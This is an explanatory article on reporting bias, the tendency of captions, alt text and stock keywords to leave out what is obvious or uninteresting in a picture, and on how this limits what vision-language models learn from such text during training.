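# Reporting bias in image captions and what vision-language models fail to learn from it

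## What is reporting bias, and how do models learn from captions?

Someone who photographs 37 people standing behind a playing field might post the picture with the caption "at the game today!" Someone whose job was to record everything in the frame might instead write "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Both captions are true. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* and point out that people sharing pictures are much more likely to mention the game than the number of people.

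Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true or visible and how often people mention it. Human readers lose little by it because they can look at the picture and see what the caption leaves out. A vision-language model (VLM), however, learns to match pictures to descriptions, describe them or answer questions about them by training on images paired with text. People wrote much of that text for other people, and a large share of it is alt text, the words that a web page supplies to stand in for an image. If nobody writes down how many people are in a picture, the model has to learn to count some other way, or it won't learn to count.

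### Where the idea comes from

The term "reporting bias", which in medicine means the selective publication of study results, entered AI research through work on text. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) addressed researchers who built programs to gather general knowledge from text, and who mostly assumed that the more often a claim appears, the likelier it is to be true. That assumption often works. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, had extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse only 126 times. But from the same texts it had extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

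To show that the spleen was not an isolated case, Gordon and Van Durme looked up word counts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, a ratio of nearly four to one, although everyone breathes and most people never murder anyone. "Was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time". These counts are crude and depend on the method. Among the claims that Knext extracted, breathing appears more often than murder, 41,215 times to 16,890, partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Gordon and Van Durme offered the numbers as a demonstration. A proper measurement would require knowing how often things really happen, which nobody knows for most things.

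Traffic is an exception, because the US government counts crashes. Per mile travelled in 2006, people were about 650 times as likely to crash on a motorcycle as in an airplane, yet web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

| | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
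| Airplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column divides the mentions by the number of US crashes in 2006. It is a rough index, since people also write about crashes from other years and countries.

### Why people leave things out

The basic explanation for reporting bias is older than the term. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which participants can expect certain things of each other. One expectation, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

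Grice doubted the second half of his maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to give no more information than is required. Too much information, he thought, might waste time without breaking any rule. But he also noted that surplus detail can mislead, because listeners assume it has a point. This half of the maxim is the one that matters for reporting bias. "A yellow pencil" makes the reader wonder why the colour is mentioned, whereas "a blue pencil" is ordinary English. For the same reason, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". A caption that gives the exact number of spectators suggests that the number matters.

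Gordon and Van Durme added to Grice's maxim the idea that people write about what they think will interest others, so obviousness alone does not determine what gets reported. A report on a forest fire will list the homes destroyed, however predictable the destruction, and leave out the chipmunks. Someone describing a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, common as it is, but not a scratch on the left bicep, which is rarer but interests nobody. What people report also depends on the kind of writing, so a sports page and a financial newspaper distort the world in different directions. Some facts are so basic that people hardly ever write them down, such as that solid objects keep their shape or that people cannot walk through walls. Gordon and Van Durme offered all this as hypotheses with examples and did not test them.

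They also noted that text can imply a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Large language models seem to learn from such clues, or at least from something beyond how often a fact is stated. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked text-only models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models exaggerate reporting bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones can overcome certain kinds of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously that models overcome the bias "to some extent" but still reflect the texts they learned from.

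Gordon and Van Durme also suggested that visual data could supply what text leaves out. Writers don't follow "John entered the room" with "He blinked. He breathed." But a program that sampled video might recognise such mundane actions and add them to its store of knowledge.

### From text to pictures

Models learn about pictures mostly through text, which often leaves out things that are visible. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) applied the term to image labels and captions, and separated "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". A bicycle may be the subject of one photograph and part of the background in another, and the captioner writes "bicycle" only in the first case. The mention rate is the probability that a captioner names a thing or property, given that it is visible. For the bicycle, this rate varies with what else is in the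 frame.

Captions used as labels don't show how often people mention the objects that are present. When the word "bicycle" is missing, the label is the same whether the street had no bicycles or had one leaning against a far wall. Misra and colleagues concluded that image classifiers of the time, when trained on such labels, ended up mimicking the people who wrote them, predicting what a person would mention rather than what is there.

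Today's VLMs learn from whole captions instead of single labels, and they do so by one of two methods, or by both in turn.

### Learning to match

A contrastive model learns to score true image-text pairs above mismatched ones. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). The team collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web and first trained a model to predict the exact words that accompanied each image. Learning was slow, which they attributed to the wide variety of descriptions, comments and related text that people attach to pictures, since this makes the exact wording hard to predict. A language model with 63 million parameters learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard test, three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Training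 the simpler model only to match texts with images improved efficiency another fourfold.

To learn which images and texts match, the program draws a batch of *N* image-text pairs. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, turns each text into a vector of the same length. The program then scores the similarity of every image with every text, which gives *N* × *N* scores, of which *N* belong to true pairs. CLIP used batches of 32,768, so each training step involved more than a billion combinations, nearly all of them mismatched. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the rest.

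Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that training minimises, the softmax contrastive loss. With **x**ᵢ as the vector of image *i* and **y**ᵢ as the vector of its text, both scaled to length one, it is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

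The product **x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ is the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and *t* is a learned number that sets how sharply the model separates high scores from low ones. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image *i*, out of all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for text *i*, out of all the images in the batch.

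Suppose that in a batch of three, the stadium photograph scores 5 with its own caption (after multiplication by *t*) and 3 and 1 with the other two. The model then gives the right caption a probability of 148/(148 + 20 + 3), or about 87%, and the loss is small. Now suppose the caption that scored 3 is replaced by one from a photograph of a different match, which fits the stadium picture just as well and also scores 5. The probability of the right caption drops to just under 50%, and training will push the picture away from the other caption, although both are true of it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling the assumption that a text from one pair is unrelated to the image of another "noisy and imperfect".

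The sigmoid loss, an alternative to softmax, treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, so captions no longer compete with one another. It needs less memory and performs better than softmax with small batches. However, it still assumes that captions from other images don't match this one, and it still treats whatever text came with the image as the right answer.

### Learning to write

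A generative model takes an image and writes text about it word by word, the task that CLIP's builders had set aside. The usual design joins a vision encoder, often a contrastive one, to a pretrained large language model. A small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into the form that the language model takes as input.

*V-GIFT* (2026) sets out the common two-stage training. In the first stage the model gets an image *I* and a caption made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is

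$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i\mid t_{<i},\,I)$$

where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers in the model and *t*₍<ᵢ₎ for the tokens before the current one. At each position the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, and the loss is small if much of it lands on the token that the caption actually contains. For the stadium photograph the model does well if, given the image and the words "at the", it expects "game". No term in the sum refers to the 37 people.

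The second stage, visual instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions. The loss has the same form, but the model also receives a question, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, where they built a model called LLaVA. They needed far more questions and answers about images than they could collect by hand, so they had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text and had no access to the images. Its input was the captions from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs with five commissioned captions each, and a list of the labelled objects in each image with their coordinates. It produced 158,000 examples, including conversations, long descriptions and questions that require reasoning.

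The object lists gave GPT-4 some details the captioners had left out, such as the position of each suitcase in a picture of people loading a car. For everything else, it could only elaborate on what a captioner had chosen to write, or guess. *V-GIFT* reports that instruction data still often comes from captions in this way, and that a model can answer many of the questions partly or wholly from its knowledge of language rather than from the image. Recent training runs are larger but still start with image-text pairs and then move to instruction data. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), for instance, describes a model trained first on about 20 million image-text pairs from the web, and later on some 6 million instruction examples covering single images, sets of images and video.

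### The whole picture in, a few words out

A VLM receives the entire picture, including everything the captioner thought too obvious or too dull to mention, but its training signal comes from the text. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe a training set-up that applies the loss only to the text tokens, while the vision tokens "have no loss". Their models take in a picture as 256 vision tokens. The caption "At the game today!" is about five text tokens, and the model would be trained to predict only those five.

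Brown and colleagues had another model rewrite the captions before training their multimodal models on them, a practice known as recaptioning. They used the original alt text only for pretraining separate encoders. Recaptioning changes which words the model has to predict, but the task is still to predict words.

Some recent systems learn from more than captions. Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, combine next-word prediction for text with a diffusion loss that trains the model to reconstruct images from noise, so the images themselves supply part of the training signal. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) trains a language model to predict the visual features of video without captions, and found that captions of the next frame worked no better as a target. *V-GIFT* keeps the ordinary loss but adds questions that a model cannot answer from knowledge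 of language alone, such as how many degrees an image has been rotated. Adding 3 to 10% of such examples to the instruction data improved results on tests of visual perception across several models.

Models that learn only from captions, and from questions built on them, can learn what captions leave out only incidentally. To predict the word "game", a model has to detect something about fields and crowds, and a representation that works for millions of different captions may well include the size of a crowd even if no single caption requires it. *V-GIFT* cites evidence that encoders such as CLIP already capture rich visual detail that the language model then fails to use. If that is right, this unused detail includes some of what captioners leave out.

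## What do people leave out when asked to describe a picture?

People caption pictures on the web for many reasons, and researchers rarely know which. Commissioned captions are easier to study because everyone who wrote one had the same instructions. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe collecting more than a million captions for the COCO photographs from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave the workers seven instructions. The workers were to describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. They were not to describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, describe what a person in the picture might say, or give people proper names. Sentences could not start with "There is" and had to have at least eight words.

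COCO captions lack some things because the workers followed instructions. For example, workers were not supposed to write that a glass was about to fall, even if they could see that it was. But Chen and colleagues did not define "important", so workers had to decide which objects, colours, numbers and positions to mention. One worker wrote "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", which gives two sizes and a position but no colours.

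### Objects that nobody mentions

Chen and colleagues estimated how often people use a word for something that is in the picture, which is the mention rate, by comparing captioners with each other. Suppose a thing appears in a share *q* of the images, a captioner who sees it uses the word for it with probability *p*, and nobody uses the word when the thing is absent. If each image has *k* captions, the word turns up on average *kpq* times per image. Now take one more captioner, who decides independently of the others, and count only the uses that this person repeats. There are on average *kp*²*q* of those. The share of uses that the extra captioner repeats is therefore the mention rate itself:

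$$\frac{k\,p^2 q}{k\,p\,q}=p$$

By this measure, "elephant" scores high because elephants are rare enough in photographs to be worth naming and English has no other everyday word for them. "Bright" scores low. Verbs and adjectives generally score lower than nouns such as "elephant" and "tennis", so captions are more likely to leave out an action or a property than a main object.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same in every picture, which makes the estimate too high. If captioners always mention a bicycle in the foreground and never one in the background, and half of all bicycles are in the background, then whenever one captioner writes "bicycle", the next one will too. The formula then gives a mention rate of 100%, although the true rate is 50%. Detecting what all captioners leave out requires a separate record of what is in the picture.

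COCO's photographs come with object labels as well as captions, so the two can be compared. Misra and colleagues did this for 73 kinds of object, counting an object as mentioned if any of an image's five captions named it. Even with this lenient rule, the most neglected kind of object appeared in the captions only about half as often as in the pictures. A single captioner must have mentioned it less often than that, and would have done so about 13% of the time if the five had decided independently. Since they were looking at the same picture and probably made similar choices, the true rate lies somewhere between 13% and 50%. It may be a little higher than this calculation suggests, because Misra and colleagues matched words to objects with a handmade list, and a caption with an unlisted synonym would count as an omission.

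Size explains part of what captioners leave out. For many of the 20 kinds of object they omitted most, the unmentioned examples were mostly small or medium-sized. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) considers size and location, which both affect a picture's composition, as possible influences on what people describe. It also considers the category of the object or scene and the context, meaning how likely an object is to have a certain property or appear in a certain scene. The paper uses what people describe as a proxy for what they find important. This works well for predicting captions, but it cannot identify things that a viewer noticed and cared about but did not write down.

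Whether people mention something depends on context, so a single mention rate for each word isn't enough. Misra and colleagues predicted captioners' words better when they let the chance of a mention vary with the picture than when they fixed it for each word. Their classifier, trained on COCO captions, learned that people mention a hat when a cat is wearing it and don't mention the colour of a pumpkin.

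### Yellow bananas and blue peppers

The pumpkin's colour is a typical property, one that most members of a kind have, and psychologists have measured how rarely people mention such properties. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) showed Dutch students grids of six photographed objects, mostly fruit and vegetables, some of them recoloured by computer. The students described one marked object so that a listener could pick it out. It was always the only object of its kind in the grid, so "the tomato" was enough without a colour word. Beforehand, 40 other people had rated how characteristic each colour was of each object, on a scale from 0 to 100. A red tomato scored 97, a yellow apple 58 and a blue pepper 2.

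Speakers named an object's colour more often the less typical it was, with a correlation of −0.86 between the typicality score and the share of speakers who named the colour. Almost nobody mentioned colour for some of the typical objects, while almost everybody did for some of the odd ones. In a second experiment, 31 new speakers named the colour of 75.3% of the atypically coloured objects and 14.3% of the typical ones. No speaker went against the pattern, though only three followed it without exception. The effect was somewhat weaker for objects with distinctive shapes, such as lobsters, which people can recognise without colour. Westerbeek and colleagues also ran the grids through software that estimates how strongly each part of an image stands out. It rated the oddly coloured objects no more conspicuous than the others, so the blue pepper stood out because the students knew what colour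 peppers usually are.

Psychologists disagree about why speakers use a word that the listener does not need. Westerbeek and colleagues think that an odd colour captures the speaker's attention because it clashes with what the speaker remembers about the object, and that people tend to mention what captures their attention. Others suspect that the extra word helps the listener. *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* describes a test of this second view using objects whose colours are stereotyped (orange carrots), variable (red bicycles) or atypical (pink bananas). *When redundancy is useful* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a speaker in which words fit objects to varying degrees. "Banana" fits a blue banana poorly, so adding "blue" improves the fit, while adding "yellow" for a yellow banana improves it little.

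The disagreement matters little for captions, because under either account people leave out the color of an ordinary yellow banana. If the cause is attention, they would leave it out even without a reader in mind. The percentages won't carry over exactly to captions, because a captioner has no marked object to identify and no listener waiting for an answer.

The same tendency appears outside the laboratory. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, studied recordings of 64 Chicago-area families, made at home every four months while the children were between 14 and 58 months old. Online raters judged pairs of concrete adjectives and nouns from the parents' speech, answering questions such as "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". Parents mostly used adjectives to describe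 features that such things have less than half the time. They did so even with the youngest children, who know least about what is typical, although parents mentioned typical features more often to younger children than to older ones.

In *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) extended the work to 4,779 rated pairs and added recordings of British adults talking to each other. On a scale where zero means "about half the time", the average rating was −0.85 for parents and −0.93 for adults among themselves, both close to "sometimes". The children's speech followed the same pattern.

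These averages are weaker evidence than the experiments with vegetables. Most properties that adjectives express are true of fewer than half the members of a kind. Shirts come in many colours, so "red shirt" would get a low rating even if a parent named the colour of every shirt in the house. To show that parents leave out typical features, we would need to know which features were in front of them when they spoke, and the recordings do not show this. Westerbeek and colleagues controlled which features speakers saw, and the two kinds of evidence agree.

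Human listeners can partly undo the distortion by inferring that a feature is unusual when a speaker mentions it. Hearing "purple carrot", for example, they can learn that carrots are usually some other colour. In another of Bergey's experiments, adults who saw an unfamiliar object and heard a request such as "Pass me the green toma" judged green to be less common among tomas than adults who heard only "Pass me the toma". This held even when the speaker needed the adjective to tell two objects apart. In a preliminary study with five- and six-year-olds, about half had trouble with the rating scale, but those who understood it leaned the same way as the adults.

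### What counts as ordinary in a person

People have defaults about other people too. Bergey gives the example of a colleague who says "We should hire a female professor", which may lead a listener to infer something about the makeup of the department. By the same logic, a captioner who treats white people as the default would write "a man" under a picture of a white man and mention race or ethnicity only for other men.

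To find out whether captioners do this, researchers need to know what everyone in the pictures looks like, including the people whose race no caption mentions, but COCO's object labels record only that a person is there. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), researchers selected 28,315 people who were large enough in the frame to judge, from 15,762 COCO images. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate each person's skin colour on a six-step scale and record whether the person looked male or female. These ratings make it possible to compare the captions of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The researchers chose skin colour because it is visible, and acknowledge that it misses other aspects of race, such as how people identify themselves.

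### Position, number, time and absence

Kamath and colleagues argue that people also leave out four kinds of information that are harder to point at than objects and their properties: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what happened before or will happen after, and what is absent. They derive this from Grice's maxims and later work in linguistics.

Most people would describe a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog as "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" gives more detail than anyone asked for and makes one animal seem more important than the other. It is also unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. Kamath and colleagues observed that annotators prefer "next to", which avoids this ambiguity.

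When people do describe a position, they normally locate the smaller, more movable thing relative to the other. Linguists call the thing being located the figure and the thing that locates it the ground. "A poster above a bed" is therefore more natural than "a bed under a poster", and even captions that mention position will rarely describe beds as being under things. If two things are about equally large and movable, neither is the obvious figure, and people tend to leave position out.

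People often write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because counting takes effort and few readers care about the exact number. They also tend to leave out what will happen next. If a picture shows a boy throwing a ball, it is too obvious to write that the ball will fall, and a single photograph rarely gives enough evidence for less obvious predictions. People rarely mention what is absent, since someone who sees a dog and a cat has no reason to write that there are no parrots. Negative sentences also take longer to understand than positive ones, which is another reason to avoid them.

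The question under discussion could give a captioner a reason to mention any of this. Linguists use the term for the question a conversation is addressing, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud. If the captioner knows that the family has just adopted the cat, the caption may well describe where the cat is sitting and what happened before. Paid captioners don't have this context because they see only a picture and a text box.

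Explanations like these are easy to find once we know what captions omit, and the maxims are flexible enough to fit many different captions. Kamath and colleagues first checked the explanations by counting how often the relevant words occur in training data, and found them to be rare. But datasets differ in their pictures as well as their instructions, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether the words are rare because of the writers' habits or because of what the photographs show.

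### Asking people for what they leave out

To separate the two, Kamath and colleagues drew 100 COCO images at random and had people caption them under four sets of instructions. The first set was COCO's own. The second came from LLaVA-1.5, a successor of the LLaVA model, whose builders wrote it for GPT-4 and asked for object counts and relative positions. The third came from PixMo, a collection of image descriptions that people dictated to train the Molmo model, and also asked for counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asked for all four kinds of information.

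Kamath and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and required at least eight words per caption, with no upper limit. Participants expected to be paid based on an estimated completion time and learned only afterwards that they would get a bonus for working longer, so they had a reason to be brief. The researchers then searched the captions for a short list of words and read the results to discard false matches. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

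| Information in the caption | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The largest differences are in the last two rows. Almost nobody wrote about absence or time under COCO's instructions, but about half did when asked. COCO's ban on the past and future could by itself explain the 2% for time, but people working under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which ask for other things, wrote about time no more often. People can supply this information but do not volunteer it, since asking would not have helped if absence and time were simply hard to put into words.

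Asking people for one kind of information did little to increase the others. Instructions that asked for counts and positions produced more of both, but mentions of time stayed near zero. Mentions of absent things rose to 12% under PixMo's instructions, for no obvious reason. Nearly half the captions written under the fourth set of instructions contained no negation, although those instructions asked for it.

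The evidence on position is weaker. With only 100 captions in each group, the increase from 8% to 14% between COCO's instructions and those of Kamath and colleagues could easily be chance, as could the gap between their 14% and PixMo's 21%. The word list is also narrow. Its only position terms are "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so "a poster above a bed" would not count. Its only terms for absence are "not" and "n't", so it misses "no parrots". The true percentages are probably higher than those in the table, but the comparison between the four groups still holds because the same list applied to all of them.

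Number fits the predictions least well, since 23% of the captioners gave a number without being asked. Most of the numbers were "two", which takes no effort to count, and Kamath and colleagues noticed that few of the pictures contained more than two of anything. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how often people mention number when there is something to count, because many of the captions without a number may describe pictures with little to count. By contrast, all 100 pictures lacked parrots, so any caption could have mentioned their absence.

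Kamath and colleagues tested whether longer captions, without better instructions, would include more of what people usually leave out. They collected captions of at least 50 words for 50 of the images, with COCO's instructions otherwise unchanged. Of these captions, 10 described a position and 25 gave a number, about twice the rate of the short ones, but none contained a negation or a reference to time. The extra length produced more of what people were already inclined to write. The lack of references to time was partly due to the instructions, which still banned describing the past or future, but nothing in them discouraged negation. With only 50 captions, a true rate of a few percent could still have produced no examples.

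### Captioners in other languages

All the captioners in that study worked from English instructions, but what seems too obvious to mention may depend on a person's culture and language. Psychologists have found that Americans describing a scene tend to focus on the main objects and their properties, while Japanese people pay more attention to relations between objects. An English speaker can say that somebody "went" somewhere, but a Russian speaker has to choose a verb that gives more detail, such as the means of transport.

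Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*. They looked for such differences in Crossmodal, a collection of 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 36 languages. They used the English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean captions. The annotators all had the same instructions, could read English and had seen the same sample caption, which should have made their captions more alike.

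To compare the captions, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 translate them into English and another model list the objects, attributes and relations in each one. They then merged the lists for several captions of the same picture, counting each item once. Captions in three different languages yielded on average 4.35 objects per picture, against 2.98 for the same number of captions in one language, an increase of 46%. The increase was 66.1% for relations and 66.8% for attributes. Many of the additional objects were in the background or were parts of other objects, such as a single key on a keyboard. Two languages shared on average 63.1% of their objects, but only 39.5% of their relations.

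People who share a language also write different captions, but the comparison allows for this because the single-language sets also came from several captions. Ye and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample of the translations for errors, and the speakers judged that 98.4% of the important information was preserved. It is harder to tell whether language or culture is responsible for the differences, since the two come together. The results also don't fully match the psychology. Japanese captions contained the most relations, as expected, but also the most objects and attributes, with almost twice as many attributes as the English ones.

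English captions contained the fewest objects, relations and attributes of all seven languages. This matters because English dominates the training data. Developers commonly filter web data with models like CLIP, which favour English text, and many train on English alone. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) argues that models trained this way learn the details English speakers find salient and the everyday categories they use, and may fail on objects such as the koto, a Japanese instrument. *JEEM* (2025), which evaluates VLMs in four Arabic dialects, adds that culture influences how important people consider background objects relative to the main ones, and whether they choose a general or a specific word.

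Collecting captions in more languages would therefore record more of what is in a picture, but not necessarily more about number, time or absence. Ye and colleagues counted other kinds of content, and Kamath and colleagues suspect that speakers of every language leave out number, time and absence.

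## What do alt text and stock keywords say about a picture?

Paid captioners set out to describe the picture, but most of the people whose words train vision-language models had another purpose, such as making a web page usable for blind readers, raising its search ranking or selling a photograph. Like captioners, they leave out the obvious, but they also omit anything that doesn't serve their purpose, sometimes including everything visible in the picture.

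### Words that replace a picture

Web authors put alt text in a page's code, beside the address of the image file, so most readers never see it. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, speak it in place of the image. Browsers show it when an image fails to load, and search engines use it too. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining alt text* that under the HTML Standard, the rulebook for web pages, replacing the images with their alt text should not change the meaning of the page.

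An accurate description of a picture can be the wrong alt text for it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the accessibility guidelines on which several countries base their laws. W3C's *Informative Images*, a draft from 2020, includes a stock photograph of a man and a woman sitting side by side with a boy on the man's lap, all smiling. The recommended alt text is "We're family-friendly", because the photograph is meant to give that impression of the company. The draft is not an official standard, but the example comes from existing tutorials for web authors. A model trained on this pair would have to predict a slogan from a picture of three smiling people.

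Other examples in the draft follow the same logic. The alt text for a telephone icon beside a phone number is "Telephone", and the alt text for a diagram of a bottle is "Push the cap down and turn it counter-clockwise". The text next to a photograph of a dog wearing a bell explains why off-duty guide dogs wear bells but not how, so the alt text mentions that the bell is attached to the collar. If the page had also explained that, the author could have treated the photograph as decoration and left its alt text empty.

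Decorative images get empty alt text (`alt=""`), which makes screen readers skip them. Whether an image counts as decorative depends on why the author put it on the page. The same photograph of a beach could be decorative on one site and the main subject of another, and only the second site's alt text would describe it.

An image's purpose also determines the wording of its alt text. Rijo mentions a W3C example in which a picture of a globe has the alt text "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's. Neither contains the word "globe". A model trained on both pairs could learn to associate globes with the word "international", which is a real association but does not describe the picture. If an image is the only content of a link, its alt text has to describe where the link leads, so an author who follows the rules may write nothing about the image.

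Purpose can also lead alt text to include more. W3C's alt text for a pie chart of web browsers lists each browser's percentage because the chart is there to show those numbers. A map in a map-reading exercise needs a detailed, literal description. So alt text records numbers and positions when a page depends on them, but few photographs are used to convey that information.

Most training sets mix descriptions, which are meant to replace an image, with captions, which appear beside an image and add to it. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *Concadia*, a collection of about 97,000 Wikipedia images. By their definition, "at the game today!" is a caption, and the sentences that COCO's workers wrote are descriptions, although COCO calls them captions. A caption writer expects the reader to see the picture and so has reason to add what it can't show, such as names and dates.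 A description writer has to decide which visible things matter, and the W3C examples show that there can be very few.

### What web authors write in practice

Many web authors ignore the guidance. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that checks the home pages of a million popular websites every year, found that 18.5% of the images had no alt text, not even the empty kind. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had something questionable or repetitive, such as the word "image", a file name or a copy of the text beside it. Both shares have fallen since the first survey, from 33.6% and 16.8% (WebAIM, 2019) to 21.6% and 14.6% in the sixth (WebAIM, 2024) and then to the 2025 figures.

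The share of alt text that was questionable or repetitive fell again in 2026, to 10.8%, according to Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that the share of images without alt text also fell slightly, but that more than one image in four still had missing, repetitive or questionable text. Together, these figures imply that between about 16% and 18.5% of images had no alt text. But home pages now contain 66.6 images on average, up from 58.6 a year earlier, and the total number of images without alt text is still growing.

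HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) uses a larger survey that covers inner pages too, a monthly crawl of 17 million sites. It finds no alt text on 13 to 14% of images and empty alt text on another 30%, so a dataset builder who collects pairs of images and alt texts gets nothing from about 44% of images. About 20% more have alt text of ten characters or fewer, which is enough for "our team" but not for a sentence. Only about 1% have 100 characters or more. For comparison, the COCO caption about the bus next to a very tall building has 48.

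About 8.5% of the alt texts that HTTP Archive examined end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because publishing software inserted the file name. Software also writes some of the more useful alt text. Facebook began generating it in 2016 with a system that recognised about 100 concepts and left out everything else. In 2024 the Firefox browser gained a tool that drafts alt text for pictures in PDF files and asks the user to confirm it. Rijo reports that since October 2026 Google has called for human review of machine-written image descriptions. Text scraped from the web is therefore an imperfect record of what people choose to mention.

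### Writing for search engines and shoppers

Alt text also has to help people find the page. Memorial University's *Improve SEO with image alt text*, a guide for staff who edit the university's website, recommends a one-line description of every photograph and says that alt text related to the page's keywords can improve its search ranking. It also warns against stuffing the text with keywords at the expense of a clear description. According to Rijo, Google advises that stacking keywords may make a site look like spam.

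Google's example of good alt text is "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch". It names the breed, age and activity, which is more than most alt text does. But like a caption, it leaves out the dog's black and white coat, which is typical of Dalmatians. People searching for Dalmatians have no reason to type "spotted" either.

Some guidance asks for information that people would otherwise leave out. Carleton University's *Alt text should appear on some images* tells its editors to focus on an image's purpose, "not every visual detail", but also to describe people by age, race, gender and location instead of by name. An editor who followed this would mention that a person is white, a detail that a captioner who treats white people as the default would omit.

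Sellers write product titles for shoppers choosing between similar things, so they have reason to name the colour, size and price, but not to mention that a pair of jeans has two legs or that the shoes in the picture are side by side. Even words that seem to describe a scene may not. Kamath and colleagues searched web captions for "under" as a sign of position and had to discard matches such as "jeans under $25". They dropped "on" from the search because it turned up mostly in phrases like "on sale" and "on demand".

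### How stock sellers choose their words

Stock agencies have the most explicit rules, because customers have to find a photograph before they can buy it. Sellers write a short title and a list of stock keywords, which the agency's search engine matches against what customers type.

Shutterstock's *Description and Keyword Best Practices* requires between 7 and 50 keywords for each picture. Keywords should describe what the image shows or "what it might represent", and sellers should remember "broader topics, feelings, concepts, or even associations". Titles should be like news headlines, answer who, what, when, where and why, and convey a mood. Shutterstock's *How can I maximize my visibility?* suggests adding "technology" and "communication" to an illustration of a computer, so a stock keyword can be a reasonable choice without naming anything visible.

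Adobe Stock allows up to 49 keywords. In *Tips for effective titles and keywords*, updated in June 2026, Adobe tells sellers to "think like a buyer" and to list the most important keywords first, because the first ten influence search rankings the most. It recommends titles of under 70 characters that focus on whatever is visually most important.

In some ways these rules produce the same omissions as conversation. Shutterstock asks sellers to mention whatever sets a picture apart from others of the same subject, such as the angle when an ordinary business meeting is photographed from above. This implies that sellers can leave out the usual angle. But competition can also lead them to include details that a speaker would skip. Shutterstock warns that a photograph titled "Flowers" will compete with thousands of others, and recommends "Bouquet of fresh red roses". Red is a typical colour for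 roses, but sellers mention it because a customer may search for it.

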